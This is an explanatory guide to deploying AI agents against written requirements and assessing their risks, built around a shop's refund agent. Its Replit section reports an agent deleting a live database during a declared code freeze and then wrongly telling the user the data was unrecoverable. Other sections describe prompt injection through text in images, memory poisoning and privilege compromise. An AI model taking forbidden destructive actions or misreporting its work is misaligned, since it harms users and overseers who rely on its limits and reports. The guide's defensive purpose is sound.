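# Deploying AI agents against written requirements, and reviewing their risks and impacts in operation

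## What it means to deploy an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. While a chatbot can explain to a customer how to return a pair of shoes, an agent can find the order, check it against the shop's returns policy and issue the refund. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and release software, screen job applications and process invoices. In each case the agent can change something outside itself, such as a bank balance, a database or somebody's place on a shortlist. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and is responsible for its operation. Deploying an agent responsibly means deciding beforehand what it may do, checking whether it stays within those limits, and noticing if it later exceeds them.

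There is no agreed definition of "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act does not define the word, though the Act covers agents because it regulates AI systems in general. The paper identifies the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), guidance from six cyber-security agencies in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, adds that agents pursue goals which their users have left partly unspecified. Both features matter to a deployer, because tools allow an agent to do damage and loosely stated goals are much of the reason that damage is hard to foresee.

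Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for deployers. The government launched it in January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks at the outset, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and equip end users to use agents responsibly. It is voluntary, and the launch statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), refers to guidance and recommended measures. The framework also includes case studies from companies and public bodies, which are good evidence of what those organisations chose to do but weaker evidence that it worked.

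### What an agent is made of

An online shop might want an agent to handle refund requests. The agent is built around a language model, which receives and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier in the conversation, and sometimes from earlier conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems so that it can, for example, fetch an order or issue a payment.

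The parts work in a loop. For example, a customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived damaged. Software around the model passes it the message, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces a request to call the order tool with a particular order number. The software runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This continues until the model produces an answer for the customer or passes the case to a member of staff. IMDA lists planning as a separate component, along with protocols, the standard formats agents use to exchange data with tools and with one another.

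Two more components, controls and logs, do not perform the task itself. Controls limit what the agent can do. They include access controls (what it can see, use or change), guardrails (checks on its behaviour before, during or after an action) and human approvals. Logs record the agent's actions so that people can reconstruct them later. IMDA added controls and logs to its list of core components only in version 1.5. It was right to add them, because a deployer without them has little means of making the agent meet any requirement.

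The shop can limit payouts with a written instruction telling the agent not to exceed a certain sum, or with a control in the payment tool that rejects any larger sum. The model might not follow the instruction, but the control applies whatever the model produces. IMDA advises deployers to prefer built-in limits, especially for riskier actions, and to add monitoring or human review where they have to rely on weaker limits.

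### Action-space and autonomy

People often describe an agent as more or less "powerful", which runs two properties together. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, without a set procedure or human approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software-engineering agent at four points:

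| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read any particular one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

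The agent at the bottom left works freely but can do very little damage. The one at the top right could do a great deal, but either a person reads each of its requests or a procedure leaves it few choices. The two need different precautions, even though someone might loosely describe both as "semi-autonomous".

A deployer can also change an agent's action-space without changing its autonomy, or the reverse. If the shop gives its refund agent a tool for cancelling customer accounts, the action-space grows and autonomy stays the same. If the shop no longer requires a member of staff to approve each payment, the agent becomes more autonomous without gaining a new tool. Neither change alters the model, so a review that looks only at the model will miss both.

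The scales of permissions and autonomy can overlap. For example, a rule that the agent may read a file only after approval limits both. Some agents also have an action space that nobody can list in full. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can attempt anything a person could do at the same machine.

### When deployment begins

Deployment is the use of an agent in real operations. It begins when the agent's actions, or outputs that people rely on, first reach real people, records or money, and it lasts until the deployer withdraws the agent. The definition applies whatever the organisation calls the exercise, and whether or not anyone formally approved it.

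If the shop runs a two-week trial in which the agent handles requests from a small share of its customers, that trial is a small deployment, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses still loses money. IMDA likewise treats gradual release to users as part of deployment, and testing as something that comes before it. Running the agent on copies of old requests, with the payment tool disconnected, would be a test. Some exercises fall between the two. Google and several Singapore agencies tried out computer-use agents in a sandbox, a restricted trial environment, and one of the uses involved running them against real chatbots. In some instances, an agent went to arbitrary web addresses because it followed instructions in text it encountered. A deployer should treat anything an agent can reach through its tools as live, even during a test.

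An agent is deployed even if only staff use it. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that calculates its monthly payroll, checks expense claims and pays salaries. No outsider talks to it, but a mistake could affect what an employee is paid. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds the government's digital services, gave coding agents to its own employees first, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. This was a limited deployment, which the agency described as the first phase of a rollout. Who uses an agent affects how risky it is, but not whether it has been deployed. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, put extra controls on its first public-facing agent because strangers could try to manipulate it.

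The hardest case is an agent that arrives inside software an organisation already has. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells a coding assistant named Copilot. Its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) told business customers that new models would be on by default from 26 August unless they opted out within 28 days. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, advice to administrators from the consultancy Convective, describes the same default for features that customers had left unconfigured, starting on 22 October. GitHub (2026) also announced that Copilot's website chat and its cloud agent, which carries out coding tasks, would merge into one experience under one policy. A company that thought it had bought a chat assistant may find that its staff have an agent that nobody there chose.

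Under the exposure test, deployment begins when the first employee uses the feature on real work, and the customer is the deployer. If deployment began with a decision, nothing would have been deployed here and nobody would have anything to assess. The customer decides which projects and data the agent can reach and can turn the feature off, so the test is fairer to the customer than it may look. In practice, an organisation has to look for agents in software it bought years ago, and leaving a setting unchanged has the same effect as choosing it. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, has a standing rule that agent features inside a supplier's software stay within that supplier's own system by default and do not act across MSD's other data.

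### The chain from model developer to end user

Several organisations are usually involved in building and running one agent. IMDA describes a chain of model developers, platforms that others build on, firms that assemble the finished agent, the deployer and end users, with other firms supplying the tools. For the shop, an AI laboratory might train the model, a cloud company host it and a software firm turn it into a refund agent. A payment company supplies the tool that moves the money. The shop is the deployer and its customers are the end users.

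A provider is an organisation that builds or supplies the agent or the model inside it. One organisation can be both provider and deployer. Dayos, a software company, is both for an agent it built to handle requests to its own IT department.

European law assigns duties to each role separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a firm builds an agent on somebody else's model, the law treats the model and the agent as separate objects. The company that supplies the model has duties for it. The agent is an AI system, so the firm that supplies it and the organisation that uses it can each have different duties.

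The split between provider and deployer also reflects what each can know. The provider knows how it built the agent and can change it. The deployer knows its own customers, its returns policy and the permissions it has granted, but may know very little about how the agent works internally. IMDA holds that deployers are still accountable for their agents' actions. It advises them to set out each party's obligations in contracts and to divide the work among their own managers, product and security teams, and users.

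### Why ordinary software release practice is not enough

An organisation that releases ordinary software tests a version, approves it and installs it. Much of this also applies to agents, and IMDA still recommends the usual tests of single components and of components working together. But approval is based on the assumption that the software will keep behaving as it did in testing, and that assumption is shaky for an agent.

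An AI agent can act differently on the same input. A language model typically produces text by drawing each next piece from a set of probabilities, so the agent may pay a refund on Monday and refer an identical request to staff on Tuesday. One successful run shows that the agent can get the case right, but is little evidence of how often it will. IMDA therefore advises deployers to repeat each test and vary the circumstances.

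Errors also carry over from step to step. Suppose a refund takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, it completes about 90% of refunds correctly (0.98 to the fifth power). At the same reliability, it would complete only about 36% of fifty-step tasks correctly. Real agents can do better than this, because they sometimes notice a mistake and recover, or worse, because an early mistake can cause larger ones. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure early in a task leads to later orders for far too much or too little.

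Leading AI models can complete tasks that would take a human expert about a full working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The models can still fail at such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* refers to task lengths at success rates of 50% and 80%, which are both too low for work such as handling a shop's refunds. METR gives no figure for 99% success because an accurate one would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A deployer that needs reliability that high has to measure it on its own work.

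The model behind an agent can also change while the product keeps its name. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models that GitHub is removing from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026, with replacements that switch on by default. Such changes do not reach every customer at once. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) announced that its default for new models would take effect at different times for different enterprises. Test results apply to the model that was tested, so a deployer needs to know which model is running as well as which product it bought.

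### The cycle

Responsible deployment is a cycle. The deployer writes down what the agent must and must not do, then assesses what could go wrong and whom the agent will affect. If the risks or effects are unacceptable, the deployer changes the design or the requirements. It then tests the agent against the requirements, releases it in stages, monitors how it behaves on real work, and reviews the earlier documents against what it observes. IMDA also describes the four parts of its framework as iterative, because an organisation that finds an anomaly in operation should return to its risk assessment.

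The cycle can also end before any release. IMDA accepts that a fixed, rule-based workflow serves some tasks better than an agent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Terminal 3's payroll agent, which IMDA presents as an example of good controls, would be hard to reconcile with that advice, and it is doubtful that a refund agent with access to payments and customer records would fit it either. Because the sources disagree this much, the deployer has to decide whether its own agent is appropriate and write down its reasons.

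Those papers become useful once the agent is running. Suppose the shop finds that the agent has been refunding customers for parcels they never returned. The payment tool may lack a check, or the agent may have met every requirement because nobody had written that the goods must arrive before the refund is paid. In that case, a better model would not fix the problem. The shop has to rewrite the requirement and run the tests again.

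## Written requirements and the deployment plan

Before the shop can rewrite a requirement, it has to know which of its documents and settings are requirements. A requirement is a written statement of what the agent must or must not do, worded so that evidence can show whether the agent meets it. For example, "The agent must not pay more than $100 on one order without staff approval" is a requirement because anyone with the payment records can check it. "The agent should be careful with large refunds" is too vague to be a requirement, because two people could read the same records and disagree about whether the agent had been careful.

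ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI (ISO, 2023), defines a requirement more broadly, as any "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". The narrower sense is better for testing, because nobody can test an agent against an unwritten expectation. But customers will hold the shop to unwritten expectations anyway, so the broader definition is a useful warning.

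Three other things often pass for requirements:

| | What it is | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | The organisation's intentions and direction, as its top management formally expresses them | "We settle refunds quickly and fairly" |
| **Requirement** | A checkable statement of what the agent must or must not do | "The agent must not pay more than $100 on one order without staff approval" |
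| **System prompt** | Standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | "Refer refunds over $100 to a colleague" |
| **Technical permission** | A setting in the surrounding software that allows or blocks an action | The payment tool rejects any sum that would take the total for an order above $100 |

The system prompt is the easiest to confuse with a requirement because the same sentence could serve as both. But the prompt is an input to the model, while the requirement is for the people who build, test and run the agent. If the prompt is the shop's only record, an engineer who shortens it to save money can delete a requirement without anyone deciding to drop it.

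Permissions cannot replace requirements either. No setting can make an agent decide correctly 99% of the time, so the shop can only measure whether it does. If a permission isn't based on a requirement, someone will eventually relax it because nobody remembers what it was for.

### Four requirements for the refund agent

The shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and the average refund is $40. It may pay up to $100 alone, must decide wrongly in at most 1% of cases, must pass disputes to a person, and must log every action. A manager might consider that a complete specification, but a tester would have questions. If the $100 limit applies to each payment, the agent could settle a $250 claim in three instalments. "Wrongly" needs a standard of comparison, and a customer can dispute a decision without using the word "dispute". After some work, the requirements might look like this:

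| Requirement | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| **R1. Payment limit.** The agent must not pay more than $100 in total on one order unless a member of staff has approved it. | The payment tool rejects a test payment of $100.01, and the second of two $60 payments on one order. Finance compares payments with orders every day. | Head of payments |
| **R2. Correct decisions.** Of the requests it decides, the agent must decide at most 1% wrongly. A decision is wrong if the returns policy would have led to a different answer or a different sum. | Trained staff decide a random sample of the same requests again, without seeing the agent's answers. | Head of customer service |
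| **R3. Disputes.** If a customer contests a decision or asks for a person, the agent must pass the case to staff and do nothing more on it. | Testers raise disputes directly and indirectly. Staff read a sample of closed conversations to look for disputes the agent missed. | Complaints manager |
| **R4. Logging.** The log must record the time, order, tool call and result of every action, and the versions of the model and the prompt. | Every payment in the bank's records has a matching log entry. | Head of engineering |

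The owner is the person who has to produce the evidence and respond if it is bad. IMDA leaves defining an agent's requirements to product teams and setting its permitted uses to senior leaders. Naming one person for each requirement goes a little further, and is worth doing because people on a team can easily assume that someone else has run the check.

If the agent decides all 2,000 requests, R2's 1% limit allows 20 wrong decisions a day, or 7,300 a year. At the average refund, 20 errors would cost $800 a day, which the shop would lose if they were wrong payments and its customers would lose if they were wrong refusals. R2 counts both kinds of error equally, although the shop could set a stricter limit for refusals. R2 also covers only requests that the agent decides, so an agent that sent every difficult case to staff would meet it easily but save very little work. The shop should therefore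 also track the share of requests that the agent sends to staff.

### The deployment plan

A deployment plan sets out how, where and in what stages the organisation will release the agent, who decides, and how to withdraw it. It contains release criteria, the thresholds that must be met before the agent goes live or moves to the next stage. Unlike a requirement, which applies for as long as the agent runs, a release criterion applies at one decision. It can also concern something other than the agent's behaviour, such as whether staff have finished their training.

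According to AvISO, a British consultancy, control A.6.2.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a documented deployment plan and for the organisation to ensure that the system meets appropriate requirements before deployment. Under its guidance, release criteria may include tests, performance metrics, user testing and management sign-offs, and the plan should take account of the people the system affects. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also lists deployment plans among the standard's requirements, along with verification, monitoring and event logs.

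The guidance also says that an organisation can deploy the software and the model separately. The shop's plan should therefore identify the model version, system prompt, tools and permissions that it is releasing, not just "Refund agent, version 2".

After testing the agent on copies of old requests, the shop releases it in three stages:

| Stage | Requests a day | Most the agent can pay out in a day | Wrong decisions a day at the 1% limit |
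|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 100 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Wider release | 500 | $50,000 | 5 |
| Full release | 2,000 | $200,000 | 20 |

The payout figures are based on one order per request and $100 per order. They also depend on the agent paying only for orders on which somebody has requested a refund, but a faulty agent might pay for others. The shop can make the figures reliable by also setting a daily limit on the payment tool's total payouts. Normal refunds at full release come to at most about $80,000 a day, so the limit could be well below $200,000.

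The head of customer service decides when to move to the next stage, once all four owners have signed that their requirements are met. Staff must check a large enough sample of decisions for a 1% figure to be meaningful. Any one owner can halt the agent. To withdraw it, engineers cut off its access to the payment tool and send new requests to staff. This is easy at 100 requests a day, but at 2,000 it may be impossible if the shop has let its refund team go, so the plan must also specify who would do the work.

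### What an ISO certificate covers

A supplier might tell the shop that its refund agent is safe because the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is for the supplier's management system, which ISO defines as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives and the processes to achieve them. One management system can cover many AI systems.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), auditors assess whether the organisation has selected and implemented controls that suit its own risks, and whether it can justify the ones it left out. Not all the controls in the standard's Annex A, which includes A.6.2.5, are mandatory. An auditor might therefore confirm that the supplier writes deployment plans and that managers sign them, without finding out how often a particular agent refuses a refund it should have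 paid. The standard sets no acceptable error rate for refunds. The shop chose 1%, and another certified company could choose 5% if it could justify that against its own risks.

A certificate is still useful because, to conform, an organisation has to assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct its failures, and a supplier that does these things is more likely to notice a faulty agent. The shop should also ask for the documented scope of the management system, which shows whether it covers the refund agent, and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier adopted or excluded, with reasons. To judge the agent's behaviour, the shop needs results from testing that agent on the shop's own work.

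### Why a limit outside the model is stronger

The model's next output depends on everything it has received, including the system prompt and the customer's messages. An instruction not to pay more than $100 makes a larger payment less likely, but a long conversation can weaken its effect, as can a customer's claim that a manager has already approved $400. If the instruction worked in 99.9% of cases, it would still fail about twice a day with 2,000 requests a day.

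A check in the payment tool, by contrast, adds the requested sum to what the shop has already paid on the order and rejects the request if the total is above $100. The customer's story has no effect on the calculation. The check is also much easier to test, since a few attempted payments just above and below the limit will show whether it works. It keeps working when the supplier changes the model. IMDA adds that people tend to write prompt-based safeguards inconsistently, while an organisation can define a system-level safeguard once and enforce it everywhere.

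An enforced limit works only if it is designed well. If the agent can also issue gift cards, a limit on card refunds leaves another way to give away money, and if the agent can edit the limit, there is effectively no limit. Even a well-designed limit doesn't prevent wrong payments that fall within it, such as a $60 refund to someone who is owed nothing.

Terminal 3's payroll agent has unusually strict limits of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use, the rates for government contributions, the rules for expenses and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Every action then goes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that the agent cannot alter. The environment checks each action against the credential, and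 blocks and logs any that fall outside its terms. Salaries and account numbers stay inside the protected area, so the agent cannot reveal them even if someone manipulates it.

The ceiling does not guarantee correct pay. If the agent approved one false expense claim within the margin, the total would still be under the ceiling. The credential therefore also limits the types and amounts of expenses. The case study does not report how often the system blocked anything or what it missed, so the argument for such limits rests mostly on how they work.

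OCBC, a large Singapore bank, restricts what its agents do instead. At its private-banking subsidiary, agents read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. Only a predefined workflow can start an agent, and no agent can decide whether to accept a client. OCBC's main danger is a memo that is wrong but convincing, which a payment ceiling would not prevent. Narrow tasks make it easier to find the step where an error began, but the bank still depends on its reviewers to catch the error.

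### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted the app's live database during it.

In *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, SaaStr, the customer, reports losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles after nine days of work. It had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's message afterwards, which cited a line in replit.md forbidding changes without explicit permission. The freeze on changes was only a written instruction to the model,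 and SaaStr found that it was impossible to enforce a freeze on Replit's platform. SaaStr also found that the agent had been working on live data because development and production shared one database.

Replit confirmed that its agent deleted the data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July and the reply two days later from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". The two men had opposite interests, so their agreement is good evidence that the deletion happened. Only Lemkin, the customer, gave the count of eleven warnings, though Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Masad acknowledged the complaints about the freeze.

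The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Hackaday's article repeated that everything was lost, but Lemkin did recover the data. SaaStr's account accuses the agent of lying, but also gives a more useful explanation, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Neither message is good evidence of what happened inside the model, and IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. For the same reason, the log in R4 has to come from the software around the refund agent rather than from the agent's own description of what it did.

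Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes him on a one-click restore from backups, and Fortune reported plans for a mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, as NDTV reported. Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, confirms the most important change, which is that the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself.

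The agent can still delete a table in the development database, and the deletion reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit now flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. The separation of the two databases did not reach all users at once, and the documentation still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and live data. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce the freeze. The new limit protects the data, but it does not prevent the agent from changing code after the user has told it to stop.

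### Can anyone specify an agent's task?

There is a serious objection to all this writing down:

1. A deployer has to write its requirements before release, in terms that evidence can check.
2. Organisations use agents precisely for tasks where they cannot say in advance what the right action is in every case. If they could, an ordinary program would be cheaper and more predictable.
3. If a deployer cannot say what the right action is in every case, it cannot write requirements that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in every case.
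4. So an agent worth using can meet all its requirements and still behave unacceptably.

The second premise is too strong. Dayos, for example, uses its internal IT agent for password resets and status inquiries, which are routine tasks with familiar answers. The hard part of this work is often understanding what someone has written. The same is true of many refunds, where the returns policy determines the answer once the agent understands what the customer is describing.

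But some refund cases do require judgement, so the objection still needs an answer. The usual reply is to dispute the third premise, because a deployer can specify limits and outcomes without specifying the steps. Shops already manage new clerks this way, giving them a spending limit and a returns policy but not a script for every conversation. R1 limits what the agent can do and R2 measures the results, and neither depends on how the agent handles a blurred photograph of a shoe.

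Suppose, though, that the agent asks for a photograph whenever a customer reports damage. If the picture is blurred, it asks for another, and then for one that also shows the order label. Customers give up on 100 of the 2,000 requests each day, and in half of those the shop owed them a refund. At an average of $40 each, those 50 customers lose a total of $2,000 a day, which is two and a half times the cost of the 20 wrong decisions that R2 allows.

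The agent has met every written requirement. It paid nobody more than $100, and it logged every request for another photograph. It made no decision in these cases, so there was no wrong decision for customers to dispute. The shop may be slow to notice the problem because the money not paid out looks like a saving in its accounts.

The limits do not help here because they cannot make an agent do what it should. The outcome measure could have helped if the shop had chosen a different outcome. R2 counts wrong decisions, but customers care whether they get the money they are owed. The missing requirement is easy to write once somebody notices the problem: every request must end in a decision or reach a member of staff within 48 hours.

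The example shows a mistake by the shop, but it is also evidence against the third premise, because the shop could have specified the missing requirement and had not thought of it. Some behaviour is harder to define, such as insulting a customer, and IMDA accepts that a safeguard built on a model may be more effective than a fixed rule for risks like these. Even so, "the agent must not insult customers" can be a requirement if trained reviewers mostly agree on what counts as an insult.

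The conclusion still holds in a weaker form. A deployer can write down almost any particular requirement but can never be sure that the list is complete. How much this matters depends on the harm. If the agent makes an unforeseen kind of payment error, R1 and a limit on the daily total still cap the loss, provided every payment goes through the tool that enforces them. No similar cap applies to the harm from refund requests the agent never decides.

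### Finding the missing requirements

The practical problem is finding missing requirements before customers do. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a way to turn vague concerns about a deployment into things an evaluator can observe. They call this context specification, and it is done before choosing tests or metrics.

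The team starts with the people who will decide on the system, use it, be accountable for it or be affected by it. It collects written knowledge, such as procedures and formal rules, and tacit knowledge, such as the shortcuts people take when short of time. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model can summarise the documents and propose topics, but that tacit knowledge usually has to come directly from people. This seems right for the refund agent. A clerk who answers the phone might know about customers who give up, but the returns policy would not mention them.

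The team then sorts the concerns, defines them precisely and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to each result. It writes a Context Brief that records the setting, the decisions ahead, the uncertainties and the evidence needed. The brief links each concern to a construct, which is a defined property or outcome to measure, and each construct to possible indicators. Holmes and colleagues give the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity, while the question of whether it shifts liability to frontline workers becomes one about accountability.

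For the refund agent, the clerk's remark might become:

| Concern | Construct | Indicator | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People give up and ring us the next week" | Abandonment: a request that ends without a decision | Share of requests with neither a decision nor a handover after 48 hours | The agent must decide every request or pass it to staff within 48 hours |

The last column is an addition, since Holmes and colleagues give only constructs and candidate indicators and leave the final metrics to the later evaluation. Someone at the shop still has to choose the 48-hour figure and be accountable for it.

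The rail operator example illustrates how an organisation could use context specification, but it is not a trial and provides no evidence that the method finds more missing requirements than an ordinary workshop with the same people. Its results also depend on who takes part. If the shop interviewed only its finance team, it would probably hear a lot about overpayment and nothing about abandoned claims.

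The brief's method affects the deployment plan because it distinguishes between what an evaluator can learn from the model's outputs and what requires observation in real use. Abandonment mostly requires observation in real use. Old requests contain customers' replies to human staff, so running the agent on copies of them cannot show how many people would give up after the agent's third request for a photograph. The shop would have to look for that in the first release, while the agent is handling only 100 requests a day.

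## Assessing risk

Even a first release of 100 requests a day can go wrong, so the shop needs to work out beforehand what the agent might do and whether the shop could tolerate the result. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break it down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? They define risk as the whole list of answers, where each line gives a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage.

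They separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. In the same way, the shop's payment tool is a hazard, and how much risk it creates depends on the safeguards around it. A short version of the shop's list might look like this:

| What can happen? | How likely is it? | How bad would it be? |
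|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges individual requests | About 20 times a day, at R2's 1% limit | $40 each on average, or $800 a day |
| A fault makes the agent refund every request | Perhaps one day in 100 | Up to $80,000 if it runs for a day |
| A customer gets the agent to reveal someone else's address | Unknown | Little direct cost, but the shop cannot take the address back |
| Something nobody has thought of | Unknown | Whatever the agent's permissions allow |

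Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage side by side, so the shop does not have to put a price on a leaked address. The last line is also their idea. Critics of a study of nuclear reactor safety had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and suggested adding an "other" category, then asking what evidence there is about its probability. The fact that nothing in the category has happened yet is always available as evidence, but it is very weak evidence for an agent that started work last week.

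### What an average hides

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives a common shortcut, multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. For routine errors, the result is the $800 a day in the list.

Now suppose an update breaks the order tool, so that every order appears to qualify for a refund. If the agent wrongly refunds all 2,000 requests, the shop loses $80,000 in a day. If requests arrive evenly around the clock and somebody finds the fault after an hour, the loss is about $3,300. (These are upper estimates, since the shop would have owed some of those customers a refund anyway.)

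If this fault occurs one day in 100 and runs all day, it also costs $800 a day on average. But the shop can budget for routine errors, whereas the fault costs nothing for months and then costs as much in one day as 100 days of routine errors. Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" for this reason, and prefer "probability and consequence". They draw a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each amount of damage. On any given day, the shop has about a 96% chance of losing more than $500, but only about a 1% chance of losing more than $1,500. Its chance of losing more than $50,000 is also about 1%, because nearly all losses above $1,500 come from the fault.

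Routine errors rarely add up to a large loss if they are independent. At a 1% error rate, the agent would make between 7 and 33 errors on more than 99% of days. A disaster would take many errors with the same cause, and an agent is much more prone to these than a team of people. If 20 clerks each handle 100 requests a day, a clerk who misunderstands the returns policy can get at most 100 requests wrong a day, at a cost of $4,000, and a colleague may notice. The agent uses the same model, instructions and tools for every request, so one misunderstanding can affect all 2,000. A manager could also give every clerk the same wrong instruction, but some clerks would probably question an instruction to refund everybody.

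IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for people to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. Finding the fault after an hour instead of a day would cut its average cost from $800 to about $33 a day.

### What makes an agent riskier

IMDA's framework lists factors that affect how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Seven of them matter most for the refund agent:

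| Factor | Raises | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive data** | Severity | It sees names, addresses and orders. If it keeps memories between conversations, it could reveal one customer's details to another. |
| **Write access** | Severity | It can make payments as well as read records. |
| **Irreversibility** | Severity | The shop may be unable to recover a mistaken refund. |
| **Autonomy** | Likelihood | It pays up to $100 on an order without asking anyone. |
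| **Task complexity** | Likelihood | A partial return with a damaged item takes more steps and more judgement than an unopened parcel. |
| **Outside content** | Likelihood | Customers' messages and photographs can contain instructions. |
| **Supplier opacity** | Likelihood | The shop has limited knowledge of, and control over, how the supplier's agent works. |

IMDA's framework covers two risks from access to outside systems: incoming content can manipulate the agent, and outgoing data can leak. IMDA also asks how much error the type of work can tolerate and how complex the whole system is, since several agents working together can behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing each one separately.

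The framework doesn't weight the factors, so two deployers could agree about every factor and still rate the same agent differently. The combination of factors also matters more than how many are present. Outside content is a small problem for an agent that can only read a public catalogue, but with the refund agent, text from a stranger could lead to a payment that the shop cannot get back.

### Thinking like an attacker

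A 1% error rate is a poor measure of the risk from someone who is looking for a request that the agent gets wrong. A dishonest customer who finds a message that makes the agent pay can send it again and tell other people.

The team can look for such attacks systematically through threat modelling. It describes, step by step, how an attacker could compromise the system, then chooses controls that would interrupt those steps. IMDA's examples of common threats include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on, and privilege compromise, in which an agent gains more access than its work requires. Rajah & Tann's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of advice from Singapore's cyber-security agency, describes a complementary method called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data as it moves through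 the system.

At the shop, the team might start with a customer's photograph of a damaged shoe. The picture could include small print stating that the warehouse has received the return and that the customer is due $100. The model reads the picture and then requests a payment, so a stranger's photograph could cause the shop to pay out money. The shop can prevent this by having the payment tool check the warehouse record instead of relying on what the model has read.

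Threat modelling also covers parts of the system that don't handle refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian edition of the guidance from six cyber-security agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions for every request or separating the agents from one another would have made this attack harder.

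The agencies recommend using published threat lists, but caution that existing lists focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. A threat model therefore also needs the "other" category.

### Sorting work into tiers

An organisation with many agents, or many kinds of task, cannot study every action from scratch. It can instead use tiering, which means sorting actions or agents into groups by risk and deciding in advance how much freedom and checking each group gets.

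Dayos used tiers for the agent that handles requests to its IT department. The agent replaced a commercial ticketing system within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | Check |
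|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: low severity, fully reversible** | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer. It proposes a solution, and the user confirms it or objects. | A reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores |
| **2: moderate severity, partly reversible** | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, faulty data mappings, failed connections between systems | Investigate the problem and propose a fix | A qualified engineer approves the fix before anything runs |
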